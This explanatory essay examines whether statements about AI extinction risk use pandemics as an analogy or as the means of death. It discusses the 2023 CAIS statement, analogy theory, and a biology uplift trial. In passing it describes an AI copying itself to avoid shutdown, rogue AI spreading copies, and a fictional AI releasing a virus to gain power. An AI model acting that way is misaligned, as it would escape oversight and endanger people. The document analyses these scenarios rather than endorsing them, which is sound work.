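# Pandemics as analogy and as mechanism in statements about AI extinction risk

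## The 2023 extinction statement and the two ways of mentioning pandemics

Since 2023, many AI researchers and the heads of several leading AI companies have warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction. Many of these warnings mention pandemics, in two different ways. Some people use pandemics as a comparison, to say that AI is a similarly grave danger. Others mean that a pandemic is how people would die, because someone uses AI to make a pathogen or an AI system makes one itself. The two meanings are easy to confuse, particularly in the best-known warning.

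The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. It reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The web page also contains a short preamble and a long list of signatories.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award (computing's highest prize) for their work on neural networks, head the list of signatories. The chief executives of three leading AI companies come soon after: Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also mentions signatories who wrote standard AI textbooks, are professors at Chinese universities, or study pandemics, climate change or nuclear technology. No one from Meta's leadership had signed. The Center's staff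 verified each signatory by email or personal contact.

Pandemic specialists who had signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* by 2024 include Stephen Luby, a professor of infectious diseases at Stanford, Leonid Chindelevitch, who teaches infectious disease epidemiology at Imperial College London, and the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt. Andy Weber, who once ran the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes, also signed. By signing, they endorsed a ranking of dangers, but they did not say that AI will start an outbreak.

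### Why it was one sentence long

The idea came from David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge. He proposed a single sentence instead of the usual open letter because more people could agree to it. On 2 February 2026, Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that for most of his time in the field, researchers had treated human extinction from AI as taboo and feared that raising it would hurt their careers.

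The Center addressed the same difficulty in its preamble, writing that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI. It hoped that a succinct statement would "open up discussion" and create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures took those risks seriously. For something to be common knowledge, people must know it and also know that the others know it. A researcher who privately worries about extinction and believes that hardly anyone else does has good reason to keep quiet. Seeing a public list with Hinton's name at the top weakens that reason, although she learns nothing new about AI.

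Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, gave a similar account to the *New York Times*. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, quoted him calling the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had previously shared their concerns only in private. Hendrycks said the statement was short (22 words) so that it could unite experts who disagreed about the specific risks, or about what to do, but shared a general worry about powerful AI. He said a menu of 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message.

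In March 2023, another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, had organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of the largest AI models. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed it, but Roose noted that few of them worked at the leading labs. The May statement initially had a little over 350 signatories, including the heads of three of those labs.

One reader of *Statement on AI Extinction*, the launch-day announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought that a very simple claim made a broad coalition easier to assemble. That is plausible, but the May statement's lack of any specific request probably mattered at least as much. The signatories of the March letter had asked companies to stop doing something, whereas an executive could sign the May statement and keep training models.

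### What brevity left out

Such broad agreement required leaving out detail. On the day the statement was published, DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that it did not specify what the risks were, how severe the signatories judged them, how to reduce them or who should do it. The point about severity is a little unfair, since nothing is more severe than extinction. But the signatories gave no probability or date and, most importantly, did not explain how AI might kill everyone.

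This is why the word "pandemics" is easy to misread. Someone who wonders how software could kill eight billion people may well take the disease mentioned in the sentence for the answer. Hendrycks, the Center's director, soon named a biological route himself. In an email to CBS MoneyWatch, which Bova (2023) reported the next day in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity*, he put AI-made bioweapons among the "numerous pathways" to societal-scale risk. So he did think a pathogen was one way it could happen, but he and his colleagues had not put that into the sentence.

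Krueger, on the other hand, has argued for the sentence's conclusion without giving disease any role. He told the Canadian MPs that the AI companies are trying to build superintelligent AI, meaning systems much smarter than people in all areas, and that nobody knows how to control such a system. Developers can instil goals only approximately, and even a small error might lead the system to take resources that people need to survive and use them for its own ends. Even if the companies avoided a quick loss of control, Krueger expects that AI would replace people throughout society, including those who hold political power.

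Krueger (2026) drew the same division the month before in the essay *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, writing that extinction could come quickly, through a "rogue AI" event, or more gradually, as people lose their influence over events. For the quick version, he referred readers to two published scenarios but did not describe how the people in them die. This shows that his reasons for worry do not depend on a pandemic, but not that he thinks one unlikely.

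### The basic terms

People who write about this subject use a handful of terms that sound alike, and a good deal of the confusion starts there.

*Extinction* is the death of every human being. A large enough asteroid could cause it. Even the Black Death, which may have killed a third of Europe's people, roughly a tenth of everyone then alive, did not come close to causing extinction.

*Existential risk* is broader than extinction risk because it also includes the risk of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would count, even if everyone survived it. The 2023 statement uses the narrower term, "extinction", while Roose's article opens with the broader "existential threat". Many other writers use the two terms interchangeably.

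*Societal-scale risk* is broader again, and vaguer. It means a danger to whole societies, whether or not it could end the species, and the signatories class AI, pandemics and nuclear war this way. The phrase also appears in the Center's description of its mission. Critch and Russell (2023) quote the statement, which Stuart Russell had signed, in *TASRA*, a paper published two weeks later. They distinguish harm to individuals from harm to an entire society, but count harm to individuals as societal if it is widespread enough. One of their examples is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and knocked more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, before people stepped in and reversed the damage.

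Critch and Russell also count extinction as a societal-scale risk. In one of their stories, automated companies begin trading mainly with one another, people find they can no longer stop them, and the companies use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to survive. The category therefore covers everything from an afternoon of stock market turmoil to human extinction, so someone can call pandemics a societal-scale risk without claiming that a pandemic could kill everybody.

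A *natural pandemic* is a worldwide outbreak of a pathogen (a virus, bacterium or other microorganism that causes disease) that nobody designed. The standard example is the 1918 influenza. An *engineered pandemic* is one caused by a pathogen that someone deliberately designed or altered, such as a flu virus modified in a laboratory to spread more easily between people.

"Engineered" describes how a pathogen was made, not whether it was released on purpose. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a biological weapon as a pathogen or toxin that someone deliberately releases to cause disease, death or incapacitation. A terrorist who spread ordinary smallpox would therefore be using a biological weapon, even though the virus was not engineered. An altered virus that escaped from a laboratory by accident could start an engineered pandemic without being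 a weapon.

*Misuse* is harm done by people who use an AI system as a tool. A fraudster who clones a voice to empty somebody's bank account is misusing AI, and so is a terrorist who gets a chatbot to explain how to grow a dangerous bacterium. *Loss of control* is harm done by AI systems that act against human intentions and that people can no longer stop or correct. An example would be a system that copies itself onto other computers to avoid being shut down and keeps pursuing a goal its developers never intended.

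Bengio and colleagues discuss biological weapons in their chapter on malicious use, and they discuss loss of control in their chapter on malfunctions. This is a sensible way to organise a long report, but it can leave the impression that an AI-made pandemic is always a case of misuse. Misuse and loss of control differ in who acts, and a pandemic could be the means of killing in either case. A person could use AI to alter a virus, or an AI system beyond anyone's control could arrange for such a virus on its own.

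### Analogy use and mechanism use

In the *analogy use*, a pandemic is another danger that AI risk resembles or should rank beside, and the speaker does not claim that AI would cause one. An invented example is "Governments should prepare for runaway AI as seriously as they prepare for the next pandemic." In the *mechanism use*, a pandemic is how AI would kill people, as in the invented sentence "An AI system could design a virus that leaves no survivors."

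A thought experiment can tell the two uses apart. If biologists proved that no AI system could ever help anyone make a pathogen, the sentence about the virus would be false, but the sentence about preparing for runaway AI would be as reasonable as before. By this test, the 2023 statement uses pandemics as an analogy. It lists them among the "other" risks, and its claim about priorities would still hold after the proof. Someone who signed only out of fear of AI-made viruses might want to withdraw her signature, but the statement itself would not have changed. The statement also does not rule out a pandemic as the route to extinction.

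The two uses need different evidence. The analogy needs evidence that AI risk is comparable with pandemics in whatever respect matters for priorities, such as how likely the catastrophe is, how bad it would be, or how much governments already do about it. The mechanism first needs evidence of *uplift*, which is how much using AI increases a person's ability to do a harmful task, compared with other available help. A chatbot that repeats what any microbiology textbook contains gives very little uplift. Even with large uplift, someone would still have to make the pathogen and release it, and it would have to spread. To cause extinction, it would have to reach and kill everyone.

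Bengio and colleagues report evidence that bears much more on pandemics as a mechanism than as an analogy. In 2025 several AI companies released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. This is directly relevant to the mechanism but limited, because failing to rule out a danger is weaker than demonstrating one, and a biological weapon can be terrible and still fall far short of causing extinction. The tests provide little evidence on whether AI as a whole deserves the same priority as pandemics, and someone could dismiss them entirely and still share Krueger's fears.

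The remedies differ as well. Measures against an AI-made pathogen include stopping models from answering dangerous questions about biology, having firms that sell synthetic DNA check their orders, and getting better at detecting outbreaks and making vaccines. Krueger instead recommended to the Canadian MPs an international effort to stop the development of superintelligent AI, if necessary by getting rid of the most advanced AI chips and the factories that produce them. A government that thought he was warning about germs might spend its money on vaccines, which could be worth having anyway but would not address the danger he described. A government that took a specific warning about AI-designed viruses as a figure of speech might set up a commission on the future of AI and leave DNA orders unchecked.

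## What it claims to rank AI alongside pandemics

The 2023 statement commits its signatories to less than many readers assumed, because several of its 22 words weaken the claim.

"Mitigating" a risk means reducing it, so a signatory need not think that anyone can eliminate it. "The risk of extinction from AI" implies that there is some risk but doesn't specify its size. "Should be" makes the sentence a recommendation, not a report of what governments already do. "A global priority" allows for other priorities, including higher ones. "Such as" introduces pandemics and nuclear war as examples from a longer list.

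The comparison also sets a single outcome of AI, extinction, beside pandemics in general, nearly all of which would leave most people alive. The signatories did not compare extinction from AI with extinction from a pandemic, or everything AI might do with everything a pandemic might do. Some critics of the comparison overlook this mismatch.

### Four meanings of "alongside"

A reader can take "alongside" to carry any of four claims:

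- *Equal priority*: governments should work on AI extinction risk as seriously as they should work on preventing pandemics and nuclear war.
- *Equal magnitude*: the AI catastrophe is about as likely as the others, or would be about as bad.
- *Shared structure*: the dangers behave alike. They cross borders, the warning comes late, and no country can deal with them alone.
- *Precedent*: the world has organised against dangers like this before and can do so again.

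The wording claims only that AI extinction risk is a priority, in the loose sense that it belongs among the things the world works on together. Even "equal" is a bit strong, since a minister can call fisheries a priority alongside housing and still spend ten times as much on housing.

Two dangers can deserve equal priority without being equally severe, because priority depends on likelihood as well as severity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pandemic kills ten million people once every fifty years, an average of 200,000 deaths a year. Suppose also that AI has a 1 in 40,000 chance each year of killing all eight billion people, which is also 200,000 expected deaths a year. Someone who ranks dangers by expected deaths would rank the two equally, although the AI catastrophe is 800 times less likely and 800 times deadlier.

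Ranking AI alongside pandemics also doesn't imply that the two risks share a structure, or that past responses to pandemics set a precedent for handling AI. One could reasonably want asteroid defence on the same list, even though asteroids don't spread from country to country. And someone who thinks the world has handled every past pandemic badly could sign the statement without contradicting herself.

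Many people read a claim about magnitude into the sentence anyway. Roose told *New York Times* readers that industry leaders wanted AI considered a risk "on a par with" pandemics and nuclear wars. The Center for AI Safety itself used the phrase "on Scale with Nuclear War" in its press release headline.

One signatory, the security expert Schneier, read the statement the same way. Within days of signing, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He thought it posed "a similar risk to pandemics and nuclear war", which people should take seriously but not panic over, and he had understood the statement to mean that. His reading is hard to reconcile with the phrase "risk of extinction from AI", but it makes sense if the examples indicate the size of the risk, since pandemics don't end species. His case doesn't tell us how many others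 signed with the same understanding, but it does show that signing is imperfect evidence that someone believed even the weakest version of the claim.

### What the organisers compared AI to

The Center for AI Safety went well beyond the sentence in the press release. Dan Hendrycks said there that "pandemics were not on the public's radar before COVID-19" and that it was not too early to set up guardrails and institutions so that AI risks "don't catch us off guard". He also wanted people to have the conversations that nuclear scientists had before they created the atomic bomb. According to the release, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the bomb, later called for international coordination to avoid nuclear war. Hendrycks said that the world had "successfully cooperated" to reduce nuclear risks and that AI needed the same level of effort.

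He made a similar point to Australia's ABC, saying that everyone recognises a nuclear arms race is bad for the world and that people need to see an AI arms race as dangerous too (Vincent, *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*).

Hendrycks used pandemics as a warning about what happens when nobody prepares, and nuclear war as encouragement that cooperation can work. These claims about structure and precedent were his own, and an epidemiologist who signed the statement did not endorse them by signing it.

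The remark about COVID-19 is accurate about the public but less so about specialists, who had been through SARS in 2003 and an influenza pandemic in 2009 and had written many plans. This supports Hendrycks's point that a country can be unprepared for a danger its experts know well. But it also suggests that setting up institutions early is not enough, because many governments had plans for a pandemic and did badly when one came.

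The nuclear precedent is mixed too. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the world's stockpile is far below its 1980s peak. But nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and several false alarms came close to starting a war. Some Manhattan Project scientists warned about the consequences before the first test, but the United States still built and used the weapon. Arms control also depends on having something to inspect, such as missiles. It is less obvious what inspectors would count for AI, though advanced chips are the leading candidate.

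### When an analogy is informative

The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed the standard account of how analogies work, which helps to tell a good comparison from one that only sounds good. *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) discusses the comparison "a battery is like a reservoir". It works because both store energy and release it to power something else. Their differences in size, shape, colour and substance don't matter, nor does the fact that both tend to be cylindrical.

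Gentner calls the familiar thing the *base* (the reservoir) and the thing to be explained the *target* (the battery). She separates attributes, which belong to one object ("the sun is yellow"), from relations, which hold between objects ("the planet revolves around the sun"). Someone who understands an analogy drops the attributes and carries relations over from base to target.

But people do not carry over every relation. When we hear that an atom is like the solar system, we infer that the nucleus is more massive than the electron, as the sun is more massive than a planet, but not that it is hotter. Gentner's explanation is that we prefer relations that belong to a connected system, especially one held together by causes. Mass and attraction together explain why the planet goes round the sun rather than the reverse, and temperature has no part in that explanation. She calls this preference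 the *systematicity principle*. Gentner and Toupin (1985), in *Cross-Mapped Analogies*, argue that the value of an analogy lies in the causal coherence it brings to a new subject. A match in attributes alone, such as a sunflower that looks like the sun, explains very little.

Here is the causal system in Hendrycks's remark about COVID-19, written roughly in Gentner's notation:

CAUSE [AND (infections multiply fast, deaths lag behind infections), waiting for deaths makes the response too late]

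Replacing the objects gives the version for AI:

CAUSE [AND (AI abilities grow fast, visible harm lags behind ability), waiting for visible harm makes the response too late]

This is a proper analogy, since it doesn't depend on viruses being tiny or made of protein and genetic material, but it might still be false. Gentner (2025) stresses in *Analogy* that analogical inferences are not guaranteed to be true. The correspondences have to be consistent, and the inferences must not contradict what we already know about the target and should bear on the question. So facts about COVID-19 can't establish that harm from AI lags behind ability, which requires evidence about AI.

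There is some evidence on the growth half of the analogy. According to *Yes, you should panic about AI* (Bregman, 2026), the independent research group METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI itself accounts for roughly 80 percent of the speedup. In that sense AI helps to produce better AI, a little as infections produce more infections. But this is one company, and a doubling of speed does not show that the process will keep compounding. The finding also does not test the other half of the analogy, the lag between ability and visible harm.

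The signatories of the 2023 sentence put AI extinction risk in a category with pandemics without naming any relation that the two share, so the sentence on its own is not an analogy in Gentner's sense. It still falls under the analogy use as defined earlier, which covers both a bare ranking like this and a worked-out comparison like Hendrycks's. The mechanism use involves no mapping, because someone who fears an AI-designed virus means an actual virus.

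### What research on comparing risks adds

Gentner's theory covers how people understand a comparison, but not whether they will accept it or should act on it. A separate literature addresses those questions, and much of it began with work on factories. Covello, Sandman and Slovic (1988), in *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons*, advised chemical plant managers on how to talk to worried neighbours.

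The manual's third chapter, *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons*, sorts comparisons into five ranks by how acceptable people are likely to find them. The top rank is for comparing a risk with the same risk at a different time, with an official standard, or with another estimate of the same risk. The bottom rank is for comparing completely unrelated risks. The classic mistake is to tell people at a public meeting that a plant's emissions are less dangerous than their drive there. This sounds like the bad argument that anyone who accepts the risk of driving has lost the right to object to the emissions. People also care about much more than the size of a risk, including whether it could be catastrophic, whether they dread it, whether they chose it, how new and how familiar it is, and whether they can control it.

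The 2023 comparison does not clearly belong in the bottom rank, even though AI and pandemics are unrelated risks. The ranking is mainly about reassurance, and the same chapter endorses comparisons that show a large risk to be large. Extinction from AI also resembles pandemics and nuclear war in most of the ways that people care about, which makes them much better comparisons than road deaths. All three could be catastrophic, most people dread them, and nobody chooses to be exposed to them. AI differs mainly in being newer and less familiar.

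In *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?*, Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990) tested the manual's ranking by asking four diverse groups to judge 14 example statements from the manual. They found no correlation between the groups' judgments and the ones the manual predicted.

Two of the manual's authors replied with a colleague in *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?* (Slovic, Kraus and Covello, 1990). They admitted their surprise that people had rated the comparison of unrelated risks fairly well, but pointed out that Roth and colleagues had used a single scenario with a calm community, and that the comparison came with a disclaimer that its only purpose was to put the risk in context. They still objected to using such comparisons to set priorities or decide which risks are acceptable, because those decisions depend on more than probabilities and expected deaths.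 Sandman, the manual's third author, conceded in 2001 that later research had not confirmed everything in the chapter, but he stood by its advice on the worst comparisons.

Slovic, Kraus and Covello supported their objection with a mock trial. They recruited 117 people through a community newspaper to act as jurors in a case against a company that had supplied asbestos insulation to a school. All the jurors learned that attending the school for three years added a lifetime risk of death of 0.23 in a million. Some also saw a table of other lifetime risks per million, including 88,000 for smoking, 170 for a daily diet drink and 11 for peanut butter, along with an expert's testimony that the asbestos was therefore no concern. Others saw the same material and a rebuttal by an opposing expert, who argued, among other things, that accepting one risk does not make another, smaller risk acceptable.

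| What the jurors saw | Jurors | Average perceived risk (1 to 7) | Found the company guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The asbestos risk only | 30 | 3.53 | 54% |
| Also the comparisons | 27 | 2.48 | 30% |
| Also the rebuttal | 60 | 3.53 | 52% |

The comparisons had a large effect, but one decent rebuttal eliminated it. Slovic and colleagues urge caution because the trial was artificial and the arguments were short. They also tested a comparison that makes a risk look small, and one that makes a risk look large might withstand rebuttal better or worse. Still, their objection applies fairly directly to the 2023 statement, whose signatories used a comparison to say what should be a priority. The comparison supports that conclusion only if someone fills in the steps between them.

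The manual also advises managers to admit their company's stake in the matter and to point to outside checks instead of asking for trust. This advice fits the 2023 case because several prominent signatories ran the companies that were building the technology. The Center listed each signatory's position beside their name, so their interest was not hidden, but the one-sentence statement left no room to discuss it.

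### The argument, premise by premise

Filled in, the argument from comparison goes roughly like this:

1. Pandemics and nuclear war deserve to be global priorities.
2. They deserve it because they could devastate whole societies, are likely enough to matter, and can be made less likely or less harmful.
3. Extinction from AI would be at least as bad.
4. Extinction from AI is likely enough to matter.
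5. People can do something useful about it now.
6. So reducing the risk of extinction from AI deserves to be a global priority too.

Pandemics and nuclear war are good examples to pick because hardly anyone disputes that they deserve attention. Ranking AI alongside them is a way of asking people to be consistent and take AI risk seriously too.

The reasons given for that agreement seem to apply to climate change as well, which is missing from the sentence. "Such as" introduces examples, so the omission doesn't mean that the signatories rank climate change lower. The Center for AI Safety also lists the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the climate scientist Alan Robock among the signatories, and neither is likely to have meant to rank it lower. In either the statement or the press release, the Center gave no reason for the omission. Perhaps climate change was too divisive, or two examples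 were enough.

The examples do affect what readers picture, however. A pandemic can kill enormous numbers of people within months, and a nuclear war can do so within hours. David Krueger's gradual scenario is much closer to climate change, which is slow and which people contribute to by going about their ordinary business. A sentence that ended "such as climate change and nuclear war" would have supported the same conclusion but suggested a different kind of catastrophe.

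On severity, a common complaint is that no known pandemic has ended the human species, so AI extinction does not belong in such company. As an objection to the ranking, this gets things backwards. If AI could kill everyone and pandemics could not, AI would be the worse danger, and it would need a much smaller probability to deserve the same attention. The complaint does work against anyone who cites past pandemics as evidence that extinction can happen, since they are no such evidence. (One qualification is that nobody would be around to record a pandemic that had killed everyone, so our survival tells us a little less than it seems to.)

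The likelihood premise is the hardest to defend. Epidemiologists can estimate how often pandemics occur because there have been many, but extinction from AI has no precedent. A defender can reply that a full nuclear exchange has no precedent either. Two bombs fell on Japan in 1945, but nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war against each other, and governments rightly did not wait for one before trying to prevent it.

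That is a good but incomplete reply to the demand for a track record. By the 1950s, physicists had tested nuclear weapons and measured the blasts, and nobody doubted that thousands of them would destroy cities. The uncertainty was about whether leaders would use them. With AI, experts still disagree about whether a system that could kill everyone is possible, how it would do so, and whether developers would fail to control it. Evidence on these questions has to come from arguments like Krueger's about imprecise goals and from studies of how AI systems behave, and the comparison with pandemics adds nothing to either. Someone who accepts the rest of the argument but thinks the probability of extinction is one in a trillion should reject the conclusion.

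Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) responded to the statement on the day it came out, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They accepted that recent progress in AI had brought new risks, perhaps including a higher chance that some future system would go rogue and wipe out humanity. But they argued that global priorities should be the most important and urgent problems, and they did not think extinction from AI was one of them. They said the world was still in the middle of a pandemic and Russia's aggression in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat.

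The pandemic half of this objection was already going out of date, because the World Health Organization had declared the COVID-19 emergency over earlier that month. The nuclear half is stronger. Hendrycks's best reply is again his remark about COVID-19. A problem's urgency depends on the last date on which action would still help, which can come long before the harm. Increasing vaccine manufacturing capacity would have been urgent in 2018, before anyone had COVID-19.

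This reply works only if there is something useful to do early, and the sentence names no such measure. It also leaves open the objection about competing demands. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) restates that objection, arguing that more urgent harms from AI should come first, especially when researchers' resources are limited. The strength of the objection depends on what is scarce. A researcher who spends the year on extinction scenarios can't spend it on biased hiring software, but writing rules for testing advanced models doesn't take doses from a vaccine programme.

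### Copies, leaks and February 2020

Some comparisons are harder to classify than the 2023 sentence because they use the vocabulary of disease in more detail. One invented example is the warning "Once a rogue AI gets onto the internet, its copies will spread like a virus." This is an analogy, because nobody in the scenario catches a disease and the warning would still hold after the biologists' proof. It may look like the mechanism use because it describes how the disaster would unfold.

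The comparison is also partly informative. In both cases, each copy can make further copies, so stopping the first few would be much easier than stopping a million. Whether this holds for AI depends on facts about computers. A virus uses the cells of whoever it infects, while a copy of a large AI model needs expensive hardware, whose owner may notice it. On the other hand, an AI system could change its tactics much more deliberately than a virus can.

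Such comparisons warrant caution even when they come easily to mind. Gentner describes an experiment in which people had to invent persuasive analogies and could draw on films they had seen. Seventy percent used the relevant film when it resembled their scenario on the surface, but only 30 percent did when the resemblance was purely structural. Since we already call some self-copying programs viruses, the comparison would probably occur to people whether or not it was any good.

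"A model that escapes from its developer would be AI's lab leak" (also invented) is an analogy for the same reason. In both cases, people keep something dangerous for research and rely on containment, so a single lapse can affect everyone outside. The main difference is that a capable AI system, unlike a virus, might look for a way out, in which case the comparison understates the problem. "A virus designed by AI could leak from a lab" uses nearly the same words, but here the pandemic is the mechanism. Since the vocabulary doesn't distinguish the two uses, a better test is whether the people in the scenario die of a disease.

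The most widely read pandemic comparison of 2026 was about disruption to daily life, not deaths. On 10 February the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer posted an essay on X called "Something Big Is Happening". Twyman (2026), in *Something Big Is Happening For Sure*, reproduces the opening and reports 82 million views. Shumer asks readers to recall February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed odd. Within about three weeks, offices had closed and children were at home. His shortened version for *Fortune*, *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), keeps the central claim that we are in the "this seems overblown" phase of "something much, much bigger than Covid".

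The "something" Shumer describes is mostly the loss of office jobs. He recounts telling an AI system what software he wants, leaving for four hours and returning to find it finished. He expects law, finance, medicine and other fields to go through the same change within one to five years, and he advises readers to pay for the best models, practise for an hour a day and build up savings. He makes claims only about magnitude and structure, whereas the 2023 signatories made a claim only about global priorities.

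Critics quickly challenged the comparison, though not all of their objections are relevant. In *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, Pavón objects that COVID-19 was fast, biological and spread regardless of human institutions, while AI's effects have to pass through markets, regulation, liability and slow purchasing. In Gentner's terms, being biological is an attribute of the virus, so that difference is irrelevant to the analogy. The rest of the objection is serious because it challenges the claim that the change will be sudden.

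In *AI Is Not Covid*, Coogan objects to the comparison because COVID-19 infections followed a logistic curve, rising exponentially at first and then flattening as the virus ran out of people to infect. This is true, but it would have been little comfort in February 2020, and Coogan himself thinks AI has far more room to grow. His better argument is that anyone could catch COVID-19, so it made sense to warn everybody, whereas a surgeon or a teacher may gain little from learning about coding agents this month. One reader of his newsletter called AI "reverse COVID" because people who work hands-on and face to face have the least to worry about.

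A more basic problem with February 2020 as a comparison is that everybody knows how it turned out. Most people ignore a worried few before false alarms as well as before real disasters. In 1976, the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never arrived. The screenwriter John August, in an explainer about AI for his own readers, likens people who work on AI to epidemiologists in February 2020. This comparison offers a better reason to listen, because an alarm deserves some weight if the people raising it study the subject. August also says that the analogy "only goes so far".

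Shumer's original essay uses a pandemic as a comparison in its opening lines. Further down, according to SFist's *AI Insiders Are Sounding Alarms* (2026), he also worries that future AI could create its own biological weapons, which would make AI a possible cause of a pandemic. The *Fortune* version omits that passage and mentions a pandemic only as a comparison.

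## What it claims to say that AI would kill through a pandemic

Matt Shumer mentions a worry about biological weapons in passing, while the signatories of some open letters specifically name engineered pandemics. Such warnings often leave out who would start the outbreak. It could be people misusing AI, an AI system pursuing its own ends, or researchers who have an accident.

### Who starts the outbreak

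Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), three people at the Center for AI Safety, including its director, give a detailed account of misuse in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. They begin with Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose members released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The attackers hoped to bring about the end of the world. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI could help people like the attackers design, produce and spread a pathogen.

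They cite an estimate that 30,000 people already have the talent, training and technology to create a new pathogen, and assume that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to that number. By this reasoning, if AI assistants gave the same skills to a hundred times as many people, the risk would be a hundred times greater.

The best-known story about an AI system acting for itself is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president. Their fictional AI, Sable, looks for ways to gain power. According to The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Sable releases a virus that spreads easily and seems mild but later causes cancer, knowing that people will turn to AI for a cure. SuperSummary's study guide of the same name as the book describes how people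 then put their factories, their robots and smaller copies of Sable to work on personalised treatments. The pandemic both kills people and makes the survivors depend on the system that caused it.

Yudkowsky and Soares are careful to say that they are not predicting this particular scenario. They think that something much smarter than people would have many ways to defeat them, including some that no human has thought of. If biologists proved that no AI system could help make a pathogen, the story about Sable would no longer work, but the book's main argument would still hold. The bioterrorism that Hendrycks and colleagues describe would then be impossible.

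Accidents get less attention. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) quotes Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's response to COVID-19 and has since founded a company that aims to detect biological threats, as worrying most about "an accidental release from a deliberate program". It also cites a former senior health official who said that AI gives people with limited experience a better chance of succeeding at experiments, but that the number of laboratories doing risky research has grown regardless of AI. To blame AI for a leak, one would have to show that without AI, the researchers would not have made the pathogen or would have handled it more safely.

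Real cases might not fit a single version. Jha's scenario combines a deliberate weapons programme with an accidental leak. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* describes a case between an accident and loss of control, in which people give an AI agent a broad research goal and little supervision, and it takes dangerous steps that nobody asked for. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) points out that it is hard to set up safeguards without knowing how some AI systems will act.

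### Four premises

However the outbreak starts, the argument that AI would cause extinction through a pandemic needs four premises:

1. AI adds materially to the ability to make a pathogen that could cause a pandemic.
2. Someone, or some AI system, with that ability would use it.
3. Defences would fail.
4. The result would be extinction and not only mass death.

What each premise requires depends on who acts:

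| | Misuse | Loss of control | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | AI makes people better at producing a pathogen | An AI system can produce one itself or get people to do it | AI leads researchers to make a pathogen they would not otherwise have made |
| Use | Somebody wants to release it | The system has a goal that a pandemic would serve | Nobody wants to release it, but containment fails |
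| Defences | They fail against human attackers | They fail against a system that may outthink the defenders | They fail although nobody is trying to defeat them |
| Extinction | The disease, or the attackers, must reach everyone | The disease, or the system, must reach everyone | The disease must reach everyone without help |

Someone can accept the first three premises and reject the last. If, for illustration, each premise has an even chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of extinction is 1 in 16, while the chance of a deadly pandemic, which requires only the first three, is 1 in 8. The first three alone would give a health minister good reason to act, so evidence for them is often mistaken for evidence that humanity would go extinct.

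### How much AI helps

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public experiment on whether AI helps novices in a biology laboratory, run in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. A group of 77 could use the internet and the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use the internet but no chatbots.

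For eight weeks, participants worked independently on five laboratory tasks that together model making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and the assessors did not know who had used AI. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) did, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

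That result suggests no uplift, but others were slightly better for AI. The chatbot group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), although none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success in a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data therefore fit anything from AI reducing a novice's chance of success by about a quarter to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

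Participants with and without chatbots both rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. As the weeks passed, those with chatbots became less convinced that the chatbots were helping, while those without them became more convinced that chatbots would have helped.

The trial is good evidence against the idea that a mid-2025 chatbot could turn almost anyone into a competent virologist. It is weaker evidence against a modest effect, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

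Other limitations could have biased the results in either direction. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and materials, which a terrorist would have to obtain, and they removed the chatbots' safety filters. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the chatbot group never uploaded a picture of their work for advice. More skilled users might have got more help from the same models.

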